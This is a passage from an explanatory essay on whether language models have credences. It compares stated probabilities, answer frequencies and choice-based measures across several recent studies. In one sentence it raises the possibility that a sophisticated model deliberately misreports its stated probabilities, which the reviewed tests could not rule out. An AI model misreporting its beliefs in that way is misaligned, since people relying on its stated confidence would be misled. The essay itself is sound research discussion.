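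One requirement is that the stated number contain all the information about the patient that the model's choice does. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, but diagnoses 50 of them and rules out the condition in the other 50. If 40% of the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill, compared with 20% of the others, the choice contains information that the number left out. The other requirement is that the model's choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both requirements hold, an outside observer can't distinguish the model from a roughly rational agent that believes its own stated numbers.

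The stated numbers failed the information requirement in all 16 combinations of model and task, and recalibrating them didn't help. The failures were often small. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability when predicting who was ill reduced the squared error by an average of about 5% or 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The models did better on the requirement about direction. Their choices clearly satisfied it in nine combinations, were compatible with a weaker form of it in six, and violated it in one, Llama on children with fever.

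These failures don't prove that a model has a better belief than the one it states. If its stated number varies randomly around a stable belief, a choice based on the same belief will add information because it is a second measurement. Passing wouldn't have proved sincerity either; Yamin and colleagues say their tests couldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

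### One latent belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) deal with the randomness by treating each reply as an imperfect measurement of the model's belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the scientific domain, it read a description of a survey experiment and predicted which of two conditions would give the higher average. They presented each case with 16 different prompts and sampled the replies at temperature 1.

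| What the prompt asked for | Prompts |
|---|---|
| A probability between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| A rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely" | 1 |
| One of five probability ranges | 1 |
| A plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient | 1 |
| A decision with a given probability threshold | 4 |
| Whether to accept a bet | 4 |
| A decision with given costs for the two kinds of error | 4 |

The last three kinds of prompt each include versions with the same four thresholds. An agent that cared only about the expected result should act if the probability is above 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%, depending on the version. A single degree of belief therefore predicts all twelve decisions. For example, if a model's degree of belief that a patient is ill is 0.15, it should screen the patient under the 5% and 10% thresholds but not under the other two. It should accept a bet that wins 9 points or loses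 1, because the expected gain is 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1, or 0.50. It should refuse one that wins 4 points or loses 1, because the expected result is −0.25.

Smolin and Wilder estimate such a number, *z*, for every case from the model's replies. In their statistical model, the chance that the language model acts depends on how far *z* is from a threshold *t*. Their equation for a yes-or-no decision amounts to

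$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{act}) = \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(t)]$$

where logit(*z*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)), and β measures how strictly the model keeps to the threshold. With *z* = 0.15 and *t* = 0.20, a model with β = 3 would act 26% of the time, while one with β = 20 would act only 0.1% of the time. The important restriction is that β must be positive, so a higher belief can only make the action more likely. Without restrictions of this kind, one real number could encode any behaviour at all, and a good fit would mean nothing.

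They fitted the equations on some cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments. They measured success by concordance, a generalization of AUROC that gives the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones.

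Two further results support the idea of a single belief. Giving every case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, predictions also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on two domains and applied them to the third. The same was true when they fitted the equations on two ways of framing a decision, such as thresholds and costs, and applied them to bets.

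They then estimated *z* from the stated probability alone. For the best models, this estimate achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other replies together, counting only performance above chance (a concordance of 0.5). For example, if the other replies gave a concordance of 0.92 and the stated probability gave 0.89, the share would be 0.39/0.42, or 93%. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

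### What the tests of choices leave open

This is the best evidence that any of the three probabilities functions as a credence, but it is weaker evidence about the size of that credence. Concordance depends only on order. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder also estimate a separate threshold for each decision prompt and use the stated probability to set the scale of *z*. If a model always stated too high a number but made its decisions as if the probability were lower, their equations would predict its decisions just as well. But because the stated number is treated as the belief, the model would appear to apply its thresholds wrongly.

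Smolin and Wilder separately compare the estimated thresholds with those in the instructions for three models, which does give evidence about the size of the stated probabilities. The estimated thresholds were closest to the instructed ones in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so the probabilities it stated roughly matched those implied by its decisions. The weaker models' thresholds were often higher when the same decision was presented as a bet.

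The prompts may also have made agreement easier. All of them included an instruction to reason before answering, and four included a probability threshold to apply. A capable model could well have written out an estimate and compared it with the threshold, and its replies would then have agreed because it reached a similar estimate each time. A medical risk calculator would pass the test perfectly in the same way, and few people would say that it believes anything. Interpretationists can answer that a calculator handles one kind of question, while these models kept the pattern across quite different subjects and instructions. Smolin and Wilder leave the philosophical question open and say that a sceptic could accept all their results without accepting that the models have beliefs.

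Both studies use only the models' written replies. They don't measure token probabilities or count how often a model gives the same answer to a factual question. So they show that stated probabilities predict choices well in capable models, but not that they predict choices better than token-level or sampled probabilities would. A sharpened token probability might do as well, because sharpening can leave the order of the cases unchanged. In Kumaran's experiment on answering or abstaining, token probability predicted the decisions about as well as stated confidence did. A fair comparison would use all three probabilities to predict the same decisions, with prompts that never mention probability.

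Developers can also train a model to make choices that match its stated probabilities. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six Gemma and Qwen models of up to 12 billion parameters on decisions with unequal costs. In one of their examples, giving a student unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. Before this extra training, the models often chose actions that contradicted their stated probabilities, and they changed those probabilities when the prompt mentioned costs, although the evidence was the same. They became much more consistent, including on unfamiliar subjects, after training on examples that combined each model's own earlier estimate with the action that estimate implied.

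On the functional view, a small model's stated probability could fail to be its credence before such training and come much closer to it afterwards, so one answer may not fit all language models.

### No privileged reading

One response is to treat each channel as a more or less reliable measure of the credence, rather than as the credence itself. Smolin and Wilder's statistical model does this, and psychologists treat people's statements and bets, which also disagree somewhat, in a similar way. Researchers would then need to estimate how much noise and distortion each channel contains, which can vary between language models.

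The approach assumes there is one thing to measure. Smolin and Wilder's test with two hidden numbers supports this assumption for written replies, but the data didn't include token probabilities, so the test can't rule out that those carry a second component. Ghosh and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between stated confidence and consistency in small models, which would be surprising if both were decent measurements of the same belief.

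The credence might belong to the model, meaning the weights that every conversation shares, or to an instance, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 90 cases, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case depended on which reasoning came before. A model's choices were also generally easier to predict from replies that followed the same reasoning.

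This removes part of the conflict between token probabilities and answer frequencies. In the earlier example with two reasoning traces, the token probability of 0.99 describes an instance that has already reasoned its way to A, while the answer frequency of 0.70 describes what the model does across many instances. A person's confidence can also change as she thinks, and we wouldn't treat her earlier and later credences as conflicting measurements of one belief.

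### No credence to find

A more sceptical response is that language models may have no credences. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that they do. Suppose a model moves through a simulated space by text commands and then describes the layout correctly. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might learned patterns in language. Probes that detect from a model's activations whether statements are true show that the model contains relevant information, but not that this information takes the form of a belief, let alone one held with a particular strength. If a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could detect those just as well.

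Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that a model can't plausibly have. If they are right, "Yes" doesn't assent to anything and "70%" doesn't report anything, which undermines both the assent measure and the stated number. The functional view is less vulnerable to this argument, because a model's output can affect whether a patient gets a test even if its words mean nothing, and an observer can still ask which number best predicts that output.

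Others think the sceptics underrate what training produces. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and can contain and use representations of the world similar to ours. This evidence counts against the idea that they are merely autocomplete engines, but it doesn't show that they have credences. Hofweber and colleagues grant that base models may represent the world and still deny that they have beliefs.

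### Where the positions part

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a patient has kidney disease, and the assistant's output and choices give four different probabilities that the patient does.

| Measurement | Result | Who would treat it as the credence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assent when the assistant answers immediately | 0.99 | Supporters of the assent measure |
| Share of "Yes" in 100 answers after reasoning | 0.85 | Supporters of answer frequency |
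| Probability it states | 0.90 | Supporters of stated numbers |
| Highest price it pays for a ticket worth $1 if the patient is ill | 0.70 | Behaviourists |

The dispute over 0.99 and 0.85 depends on whether "Yes" expresses how strongly the assistant believes something or is a choice about what to answer. If it is a choice, both figures may show only that the assistant considers the disease more likely than not and that its training rewarded right answers. One could test this by raising the penalty for a wrong "Yes" while keeping the evidence the same. If the share of "Yes" answers fell but the stated probability didn't, the share would depend on the stakes as well as on belief.

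Choosing between 0.90 and 0.70 is harder. A behaviourist may infer a credence of 0.70 from the price, but a cautious buyer who was 90% sure might also refuse to pay more than $0.70. Smolin and Wilder's equations would support 0.90, because the stated number sets their scale. We can infer a credence from choices only if we assume something about what the chooser values, and it is unclear what to assume about a language model.

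Mentalists want evidence of an internal state that causes both what the assistant states and what it chooses, so they would not accept any of the four figures for its predictions alone. Kumaran's steering of Gemma 4 provides some evidence, because the model's stated confidence and its abstentions seemed to share an internal cause. But that cause could be a readiness to commit to an answer rather than a judgment of whether the answer is correct, and mentalists would call only the judgment a belief.
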